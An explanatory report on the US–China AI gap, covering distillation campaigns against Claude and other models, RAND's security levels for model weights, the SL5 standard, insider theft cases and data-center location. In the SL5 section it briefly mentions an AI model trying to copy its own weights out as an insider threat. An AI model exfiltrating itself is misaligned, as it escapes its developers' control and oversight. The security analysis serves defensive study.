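Going second helps because a developer learns from a rival's success that a method can work, and sometimes how. Google DeepMind published few details when it announced AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, a small academic team had built a system that came fairly close to its accuracy. Several developers also imitated OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which works through a problem in writing before answering, within months. One imitator was DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI estimates took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, about a tenth of Epoch AI's rough guess for o1.

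A developer that needs a month or two to work out a rival's new method and three months to train a model with it will release that model four or five months late, however many chips its country owns. That delay is close to the shortest lags that Epoch AI has measured.

But American developers also read what Chinese developers publish, so Epoch AI doubts that borrowing methods favors the side with fewer chips enough to make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Shared methods reduce the computing power that every developer needs to reach a given level of capability, and the developer with more chips can use the computing power it saves to go further.

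#### Doing more with each chip

Chinese developers may also use their chips better because they have fewer of them. DeepSeek, for example, devised a way for a model to use less memory to store the text it is working on. A developer with a small budget also loses less money when it tries an unusual method and the run fails.

Prices suggest that some Chinese models are cheap to run. In UK AISI's tests, a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These prices reflect profit margins and discounts, so they exaggerate the difference in efficiency. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks but up to 41% more expensive on the other two.

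### Where the shortage shows

AI developers spend most of their computing budgets on experiments that help them choose the data, designs and training methods for the final training run. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spent much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying others' methods had not spared them the cost of research.

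A developer with a tenth of the computing power can still do a good final training run but has to skip many experiments. This should make it slower to discover new methods than to adopt existing ones. Consistent with this, Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of chips, came up with the transformer (the design behind modern language models), the rules for predicting how models improve with scale, and reasoning models. Chips may not be the only reason. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the American companies can also attract more of the best people.

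The size of a developer's service is a less reliable sign. In July 2026, Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But most people who use Claude do not go through OpenRouter, and all five Chinese models were open-weight, so companies elsewhere could run them on their own chips. Publishing the weights lets a developer with few chips reach many users. It also gives up much of the revenue, which may be one reason Chinese AI companies earn so much less than OpenAI and Anthropic.

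Chinese models are now good enough to compete for revenue from coding. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid sales growth, but they think nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1. A chip shortage will affect a Chinese company more if customers want its product than if its model mostly attracts researchers.

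Chinese developers have said little in public about how the shortage affects them. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be "actually widening", but that remark does not address the cause. Martin Lau's complaint about the November 2026 rule on renting chips bears more directly on the shortage, because Tencent is one of the companies that would have to find other chips.

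### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distill a rival's model starts with a pretrained model of its own, called the student. It writes or collects many prompts, such as programming problems, and sends them to the rival's model, called the teacher, which returns answers as text. The developer usually discards bad answers, such as programs that fail when run, and then trains the student on the rest.

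During training, the student sees a prompt x and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how little probability the student gave to the tokens the teacher actually chose. For an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is

L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the student's probability for each token given everything before it. If the student gave the teacher's next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it would add only 0.69. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the total over all the answers as small as possible, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

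In distillation's original sense, the student model learns from the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token, not only from the token the teacher produced. If the teacher gave "rises" and "increases" almost equal probabilities, the student learns that from one example. An outsider who sees only the finished text has to infer it from many answers. Companies that distill their own large models into small ones have the probabilities, which gives them an advantage over anyone copying from outside.

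A copier can also use the teacher model in reinforcement learning, where the student model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The teacher can score the attempts or generate the tasks. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it may find solutions that the teacher never produced.

### What Anthropic and the US government reported

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and Claude's answer. The company says it identified the developers with high confidence from technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when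 Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic did not publish the number of tokens. Epoch AI uses the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's assumption of about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would put the 16 million exchanges at 160 billion tokens. The true average could be much lower. American agencies later described billions of tokens from millions of requests, which could mean as few as 1,000 tokens per request.

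| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange | Abilities it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.15 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | 3.4 billion | Coding, data analysis, using tools and computers, interpreting images |
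| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | 13 billion | Coding and using tools with little supervision |

By comparison, Zhipu AI pretrained its 2024 model GLM-4 on ten trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI. The 160 billion tokens would be 1.6% of that, and the lower estimate would be 0.16%. Some of the copiers' tokens are their own prompts, from which the student model learns less.

A small share of the data can still have a large effect. Most of a pretraining corpus is ordinary text, from which a model learns language and general knowledge, whereas Claude's answers are worked examples of the skills that make a model useful for paid work. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens, in 800,000 examples, to distill R1 into smaller models. By the higher estimate, MiniMax collected more than 30 times that many tokens from Claude, while DeepSeek collected less than half that many.

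Anthropic argues that its findings support export controls, because distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips. A rough calculation only partly supports this. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use, and R1 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time. A student model of that size would need about 3.6 × 10^22 operations to learn from 160 billion tokens. A thousand H100s running at a fifth of their peak speed could do this in about a day. The chips matter mainly before and after that step, when the developer pretrains the student and improves it by reinforcement learning.

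#### The September advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies said the six companies had been extracting answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also said that by mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

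In a passage quoted by CNN, the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, not just a supplement to it. They based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is good evidence that the companies valued the answers but does not show how good their models would have been without those answers. That would require comparing them with similar models trained on other data.

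The advisory also challenged the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent on training, because that figure leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure is plausible for the computing power used in the final training run alone. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An H100 running at a fifth of its peak speed would need 2.3 million hours, which would cost $4.6 million at $2 an hour. But this excludes experiments, salaries and data. If some of the data came from American models, American developers had paid for part of the research behind V3. The $5.6 million is therefore a poor guide to the cost of reaching the frontier from scratch.

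### How much does distillation add?

The best public evidence comes from developers who distilled models openly. DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion weights on R1's answers, and that model scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97% for R1. On a harder set of science questions, it scored 62% and R1 scored 72%. Much smaller models did far worse, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 34% on the science questions, so a model needs to be a certain size to reproduce the abilities of the model it is distilled from.

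Epoch AI converts such results into savings in computing power. Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed several-fold for science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more for mathematics. These tests are narrow, and the savings shrink when a model has to be good at many things. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly on other models' answers, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods behind this saving. Overall, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power "several times" without closing it.

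That guess is enough to account for the months that the earlier calculation left unexplained. If distillation makes Chinese computing power worth three times as much, the effective gap falls from sevenfold to 2.3-fold, and the expected lag falls from 11 months to 5. The real lag is mostly between four and eight months. Distillation could therefore be a large part of the explanation, but other advantages worth a factor of three would produce the same result. For example, a Chinese developer might devote more of its chips to a single model.

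Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on cyber tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Moonshot had trained it mostly on Claude's answers. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so answers to them would be missing from the training data. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3.

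The idea is reasonable, but the timing limits how much it can explain. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 on July 16, which left Moonshot less than seven weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them. Fable could have improved the finished model but not supplied most of its ability. Older Claude models could have supplied more. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which would help explain the model's quality without any copying. Chinese models also do not always do worse on cyber tasks. Epoch AI puts their lag on these tasks at six to seven months, about the same as their average lag on its general index.

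Distillation has limits that more prompts cannot overcome. A developer can distill only a model it can query, so American companies can protect their best systems by keeping them private or offering them only to selected customers. Reasoning over long tasks also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes chips. Above all, training on another model's answers helps a developer catch up but gives it no direct way to get ahead.

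In April 2026, Epoch AI forecast that the gap between American and Chinese developers would stay about the same or grow over the next two or three years. American developers are about to get data centers with millions of chips each, while export controls and low domestic production hold Chinese developers back. American companies can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research. This effect was modest at the time of the forecast, but it would turn an advantage in inference chips into an advantage in research.

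### Is distillation theft?

China's government rejects the accusations. According to CNN, its embassy in Washington called the American complaints a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry, and foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's progress reflected its own strength in science and technology. The embassy had earlier said that Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously, TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports. These general denials do not address Anthropic's specific claims about accounts that it traced to particular researchers.

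Distillation is a normal technique. Anthropic and OpenAI use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and Epoch AI mentions unconfirmed suggestions that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's. For Fortune (2026), the open question in Anthropic's complaint was where "industry standard practice" ends. The American agencies accept that the technique is legitimate but object to coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts and efforts to get around providers' controls, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

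Under American law, a copier who uses false accounts to get around a ban on Chinese customers breaches the supplier's terms of service, and so its contract. Copyright gives the supplier little help, because it protects the work of human authors and a model wrote the answers. Trade-secret law lets people reverse-engineer a product they obtained honestly, but it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. A claim of theft would therefore rest more on the false accounts than on training a model on the answers. The supplier would still have to persuade a court that answers it sells to millions of customers contain a secret.

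The US government may not need to win that argument because, according to Just Security, it has its own interest in keeping these abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, whatever rights the companies have. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened firms whose distillation amounts to "IP theft" with sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's earlier plans would worry Chinese developers much. The Entity List's limits on chip sales might not worry them much either, because every company headquartered in China already needs a license to buy advanced chips.

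## How could a state steal the model itself, and how well is it guarded?

A thief who takes a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including those that the developer's filters keep from ordinary customers, while a company that distills the model gets only some of them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organization RAND (2024) examined how developers could prevent such theft. It graded attackers and defenses on two matching five-step scales, which later work has continued to use.

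### What can a thief take?

The weights are the most obvious target, but to run a stolen model, a thief also needs its architecture, the plan of how the parts of the network fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to guard than the weights, because it is a small amount of information and many engineers need it for their work. A thief might also be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Keeping the architecture secret therefore gives little protection once the weights are stolen.

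The weights are easier to guard than most secrets. The file is large, so copying it takes time, and hardly anyone needs to read it directly. Researchers can query the model through an interface that gives no access to the file.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how used to make a model, such as better ways to arrange the network, prepare training data or speed up the finished system. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework to these insights and explain why they are harder to contain. The same insight may exist in source code, a design document, a slide and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Some of the most valuable insights are also very short. Experts at RAND's workshop said an idea like the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a party conversation.

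Stolen weights let a thief run one model, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, so stealing a year's worth of methods could help a thief almost as much as tripling its chips. But rivals often work out new methods themselves, as several did within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, so stealing a method may save only months.

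### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and security staff at AI companies. They defined five grades of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC), which combines people, time, money and existing access. Each security level (SL) describes a system that could probably stop attackers of the grade with the same number. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, that such a system could "plausibly" stop most top-priority operations.

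| Attacker | Scale of the operation | Level needed | Main defenses added at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
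| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | SL3 | Few, centrally managed copies; access only through restricted interfaces; a program against insider threats |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | SL4 | Weights encrypted while in use, hardware limits on outgoing data, stricter checks on staff |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Complete isolation of stored weights from outside networks, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

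Each level includes all the defenses of the levels below it. The higher levels also require independent layers of security, in case an attacker gets through one. RAND recommends two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The difference between OC4 and OC5 matters most for theft by a state. RAND estimates that the most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a few top priorities. A developer at SL4 could expect to withstand a state's routine espionage but not an all-out campaign. Whether a state would consider an AI model worth such a campaign depends on how it sees its own prospects. A government that expects its developers to catch up within nine months has less reason to spend $1 billion on a theft than one that expects them to fall further behind.

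#### Many ways in

RAND lists 38 methods of attack, or "vectors", in nine classes. Four classes are familiar from ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing login details, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, including distillation; eavesdropping and other unusual ways into data or networks; physical break-ins; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, such as bribing an employee or placing an agent on the staff. For most of the 38, RAND found evidence of use in a real attack.

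A defense against one class of attack does little against the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine classes gave an attacker an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Blocking one class completely would reduce that chance only to 34%, while halving the risk in every class would reduce it to 20%. The calculation shows why RAND wants broad defenses and warns that heavy spending against one kind of attack cannot make up for neglecting another.

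Eight of the 38 vectors are probably feasible only for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defense against those eight. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed about the methods of the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

#### Protecting weights while they are in use

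Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or moving between computers. But chips need the weights in readable form to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server might copy the weights from memory. Confidential computing addresses this by keeping the decryption key in hardware that even the server's administrator cannot read, and by blocking other software from the memory the processor is using. Before sending the key, the developer can check a signed report from the chip confirming that it is genuine and running approved software.

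RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production. It still has gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and that chip suppliers do not promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware.

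Experts agreed less about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others called that unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces reduce the conflict by letting more people work with the model without being able to copy it.

### How long does a model take to leave the building?

RAND's SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. An intruder who gets past every other defense can then copy the weights out only slowly. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it out takes 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours, at one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, and 8 million seconds, about three months, at one megabit (10⁶ bits) per second.

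| Limit on outgoing data | One-terabyte model | 2,000 pages of plain text (6 megabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.05 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 48 seconds |
| 250 kilobits per second | About a year | 3.2 minutes |

If the transfer takes three months, the developer's security staff have a good chance of noticing it. The file also loses value during the transfer, since a better model may have replaced it within a year. The same limits are useless for protecting documents, which is another reason insights are so hard to contain.

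A limit on outgoing data also slows the model's legitimate output. At four bytes per token, one megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 600 people who each receive 50. A public service with 600,000 simultaneous users would need a gigabit per second, and at that speed a thief could send out a one-terabyte model in about two hours. The developer could limit each server separately, but the total would still matter because a thief could send the model out in pieces through different servers.

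This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use and fail to stop thieves. Both views can be right for different systems, because a limit suits a model that a few hundred researchers use internally much better than one that serves the public.

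Network transfer limits work best on large models, which take longer to send. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one would halve the times in the table, while a model of several trillion weights would take several times longer. These limits don't stop someone from carrying the model out on a one-terabyte drive, so the strictest security levels also control which devices people bring in and take out.

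### The SL5 standard of 2026

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded a year earlier, published the first draft of a standard for reaching it. The group's participants include AI developers, data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to.

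The draft focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing secure buildings and getting chipmakers to change their designs. It describes a network with no internet connection that contains "weight enclaves", the only places where software can use the weights directly. An enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and anything too large for that limit must leave on an encrypted drive. Researchers can experiment more freely in the rest of the network, where they can query the model but cannot reach its weights.

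The rules for the buildings resemble those for government rooms that hold secret intelligence. They ban wireless devices, allow windows only where safety codes require them, and require at least two approved people to be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues also treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but the first draft has no measures aimed specifically at that threat.

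#### What SL5 would leave exposed

The standard is mainly for a company that uses its best models to automate its own research, at a stage when internal use may be worth more than sales. An isolated network cannot serve customers over the internet, so a model on public sale would have to run somewhere else, with weaker protection. RAND made a similar exception for "production use" and called for more research into protecting models that serve the public. SL5 could therefore protect a developer's newest model before release, but a state willing to wait until then would face an easier target.

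The schedule may also be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues explain the urgency by citing OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. If both forecasts are right, the protection could come up to a year after the systems that most need it.

Nobody knows whether encrypted links between distant sites could withstand attacks by the most capable states. If they can't, sites holding copies of the weights could exchange large amounts of data only on physical drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The standard's requirements for AI chips also exceed what current products offer, and new hardware security features take years to develop.

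Private companies also have limited powers to investigate their employees. An employee who already works for a foreign intelligence service has a legitimate login and a plausible reason to be in the building. The standard proposes five grades of vetting and monitoring, and the higher grades include interviews with the employee and references. It leaves open whether such vetting and monitoring can replace a government security clearance.

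The SL5 team is building mock data centers in coordination with leading developers, according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Government help would be most useful where companies cannot easily act alone, such as vetting staff and learning about foreign intelligence operations.

### Guarding what people know

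Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a separate scale for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five grades of attacker. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors, six of them new. The new ones include former employees and "elicitation", drawing information out of someone in conversation. The experts considered human intelligence gathering the greatest threat. They also thought even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or badly configured systems.

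The main defense is to divide knowledge into compartments so that no one person knows everything. At ISL2, a developer informally limits sensitive research to the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, document labels, a ban on personal devices for AI research, and software that monitors employees for unusual behavior. At ISL4, staff must report personal relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel, and the most sensitive work takes place in shielded, soundproof rooms. ISL5 rules out remote work on the protected insights and calls for on-site living quarters.

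These rules could slow the research they protect. AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, which is harder when work is split into compartments, and many would probably rather work somewhere else than live on the premises. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered the physical measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worthwhile. Neither group had to show how much a stolen insight would harm the developer, and the framework doesn't measure that harm.

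A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights would be reasonable if the developer expected competitors to discover most of its methods within a few months anyway. ISL2 would be a poor choice for a method that rivals are unlikely to find for years, because it is meant to stop only opportunistic attackers.

### How well do developers protect their models now?

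The most specific outside estimate is still the Financial Times's, which put OpenAI's and Anthropic's defenses at or just below RAND's third level. If it is accurate, neither company could count on stopping an OC4 operation, and the most capable states can carry out more than 100 of those a year. But the newspaper's sources were anonymous, and RAND offers its levels as rough guides for security teams, not as pass-or-fail tests.

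Anthropic's commitments are consistent with that estimate. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The controls are aimed primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers. "Level 3" refers to Anthropic's own scale, but its aim is similar to that of RAND's SL3.

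Developers have good reasons to stop at about this level. SL1 and SL2 are mostly standard good practice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already follow it to protect their insights. Security starts to interfere with work at SL3, and SL4 and SL5 would probably change how the whole company operates. A company that isolates its network and restricts its researchers bears the full burden, while the public gets most of the benefit of keeping a dangerous model from a hostile state. A developer that slows down for security may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

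### Known cases

At least one leading model has leaked, and arguably two. RAND cites press reports on leaks of models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. Neither company could take the files back once they were on the internet, which shows how little control a developer has after losing a copy. Neither leak was a spying operation by a state.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. In the terms of RAND's later report, the hacker stole insights and not weights. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign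 government.

#### Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involves Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, more than 1,000 according to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges concerned these trade secrets, not the weights of any model.

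Ding meanwhile founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential backers that it could copy and improve on Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his identification card to make it look as though he was in the office. He still worked at Google in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer.

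A jury convicted former Google engineer Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for stealing trade secrets. The US State Department has since imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

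Although the case is therefore weak evidence of state espionage, it is strong evidence of the risk from insiders. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding kept uploading files for more than eleven months. A trained agent would presumably have been more careful. Ding didn't need advanced hacking because his job gave him access. ISL3's controls on where employees can send sensitive files are meant to stop this kind of theft.

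#### Khanna's letters

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September 2026. He asked about the companies' defenses and requested data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights. Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French version of a Reuters report. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

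Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead immediately by stealing the weights of an advanced model. The theft would erase the lead in finished models that day, but not necessarily the lead in chips or in the next model the developer trains.

### What does the lack of public cases show?

A skilled thief copies the model and leaves the original file in place, so the victim may not notice. The thief has good reason to keep quiet, and a victim that does notice may prefer not to tell its customers and investors. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

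How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how often such thefts come to light. Suppose an analyst thought at the outset that there was a 30% chance that some state had stolen a frontier model's weights. If 80% of such thefts became public within a few years, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 8%:

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08

If only 10% became public, the estimate should fall only from 30% to 28%. RAND's interviews point toward this second case. The 30% starting figure is arbitrary, and someone who starts at 5% can use the same calculation and end a little lower. A lack of public cases is weak evidence that weights are safe, though it doesn't suggest that anyone has stolen them.

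MiniMax and the other Chinese companies accused of distillation probably did not have the weights of the models they were copying. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models. MiniMax, for example, turned to copying a new Claude model within a day of its release, according to Anthropic. A company that already had Claude's weights could have queried the model on its own chips, without fake accounts or the risk of exposure.

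This is much weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence agencies. An agency that had stolen a model might keep it from commercial developers, because every additional user would increase the risk of discovery. It could also use the model for hacking or analysis without publishing anything outsiders could test.

The lack of reported thefts so far is also a weak guide to the future. States have more reason to attempt a theft now than in 2023, because a model that can find serious security flaws or speed up AI research is worth more to an intelligence agency than one that could only write decent essays. If the Financial Times' sources are right, the defenses states would face are still built mainly to stop criminals and insiders.

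## Does keeping the chips in one country make theft harder?

If developers' defenses are built mainly to stop criminals and insiders, keeping the models out of other governments' reach could make up for some of the weakness. The argument for keeping AI chips in the United States as a protection against theft has four steps:

1. A model's weights must be present in every data center that trains the model or serves it to customers.
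2. A government can reach any data center on its soil through its courts, its police and the people who work there.
3. Every foreign site therefore gives some government a chance to take the weights.
4. A developer with fewer foreign sites is harder to steal from.

The best-known version of the argument for keeping the chips in one country comes from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay he published soon after leaving OpenAI. He was alarmed by reports that companies might build their largest data centers in the Middle East. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits there, and putting the data center abroad to building and storing nuclear bombs there. He warned that a local ruler could steal the weights and perhaps send them to China, seize the building and use its chips, or gain leverage by hinting that he might do either.

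In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues American export licenses, adopted much of this reasoning. It wrote that exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, raises the risk of theft or diversion even if the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally. But BIS still treated 18 countries as low-risk, and Aschenbrenner would accept data centers in close democratic allies. Their argument supports choosing host countries carefully, but it gives little reason to move chips back to the United States from an ally such as Norway.

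### Do the weights follow the chips?

Concentrating chips in one country does not necessarily keep the weights there, because running a copy of a frontier model takes few chips. About 18% of the world's AI computing power, or 4 million H100 equivalents, is outside both the United States and China. That is enough to run 100,000 copies of a frontier model at 40 H100s each. A developer that runs its model at even one small foreign site exposes the weights to theft there, even if 99% of its chips are at home.

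Developers put copies of their models abroad because they have customers there, and BIS accepted that American companies may need to do this to give those customers good service. For chat, the delay caused by distance is a weak reason to do it. Light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a round trip between Abu Dhabi and Virginia, roughly 11,000 kilometers apart, takes at least 0.11 seconds. A 500-token answer takes ten seconds to generate at 50 tokens per second, so someone chatting with the model would hardly notice the delay. It would matter more for a voice assistant or a program that makes hundreds of short requests in a row.

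Some customers are also required by law to keep their data in their own country, and a developer may not find enough electricity in the United States. But a developer could keep its newest model in the United States for a while and serve older ones abroad, and most users would lose little.

### What can a host government reach?

The strongest argument that location matters is that physical access helps a thief in ways that a network connection does not. A side-channel attack works out secrets from a machine's power use, timing or radio emissions, and Aschenbrenner points out that such attacks are much easier for someone next to the machine. Confidential computing may not stop them, because chip suppliers do not promise that it will withstand physical attacks. A burglar might have a few minutes with a server, but the host country's government could keep it for months and order local employees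 to help and say nothing.

The case for keeping the chips in the United States is weaker when the thief is a country other than the one hosting them. Chinese agents have no legal powers in Dublin or Abu Dhabi, so they would have to recruit staff or break in, just as they would in Texas. Whether that is easier than in Texas depends on the local police and counterintelligence, and on how much the host government wants to please Beijing.

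The US government also has powers at home that it lacks elsewhere. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner argues that only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centers well enough. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. If security depends on government protection, sites within reach of American agencies have an advantage. But the expert was talking about American companies, so the estimate also implies that being in the United States does little to prevent theft until the government provides that protection.

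### Attacks that work from anywhere

RAND sorted the ways of stealing weights into nine classes. A foreign site changes some of them a lot and others hardly at all.

| Class of attack | What a foreign site changes |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code, stealing login details, breaking access controls, bypassing access controls (four classes) | Little, because the attacker can work over the network from any country, though every extra site is one more system to keep secure |
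| Attacks specific to AI, including distillation | Almost nothing, because most of them use the model's ordinary interface |
| Eavesdropping and other unusual ways into data or networks | Some, because the host can tap local lines and place sensors nearby |
| Physical break-ins | A great deal, because the host controls the police and can enter by law |
| Attacks through suppliers | Some, because local builders and repair firms get access and shipments travel farther |
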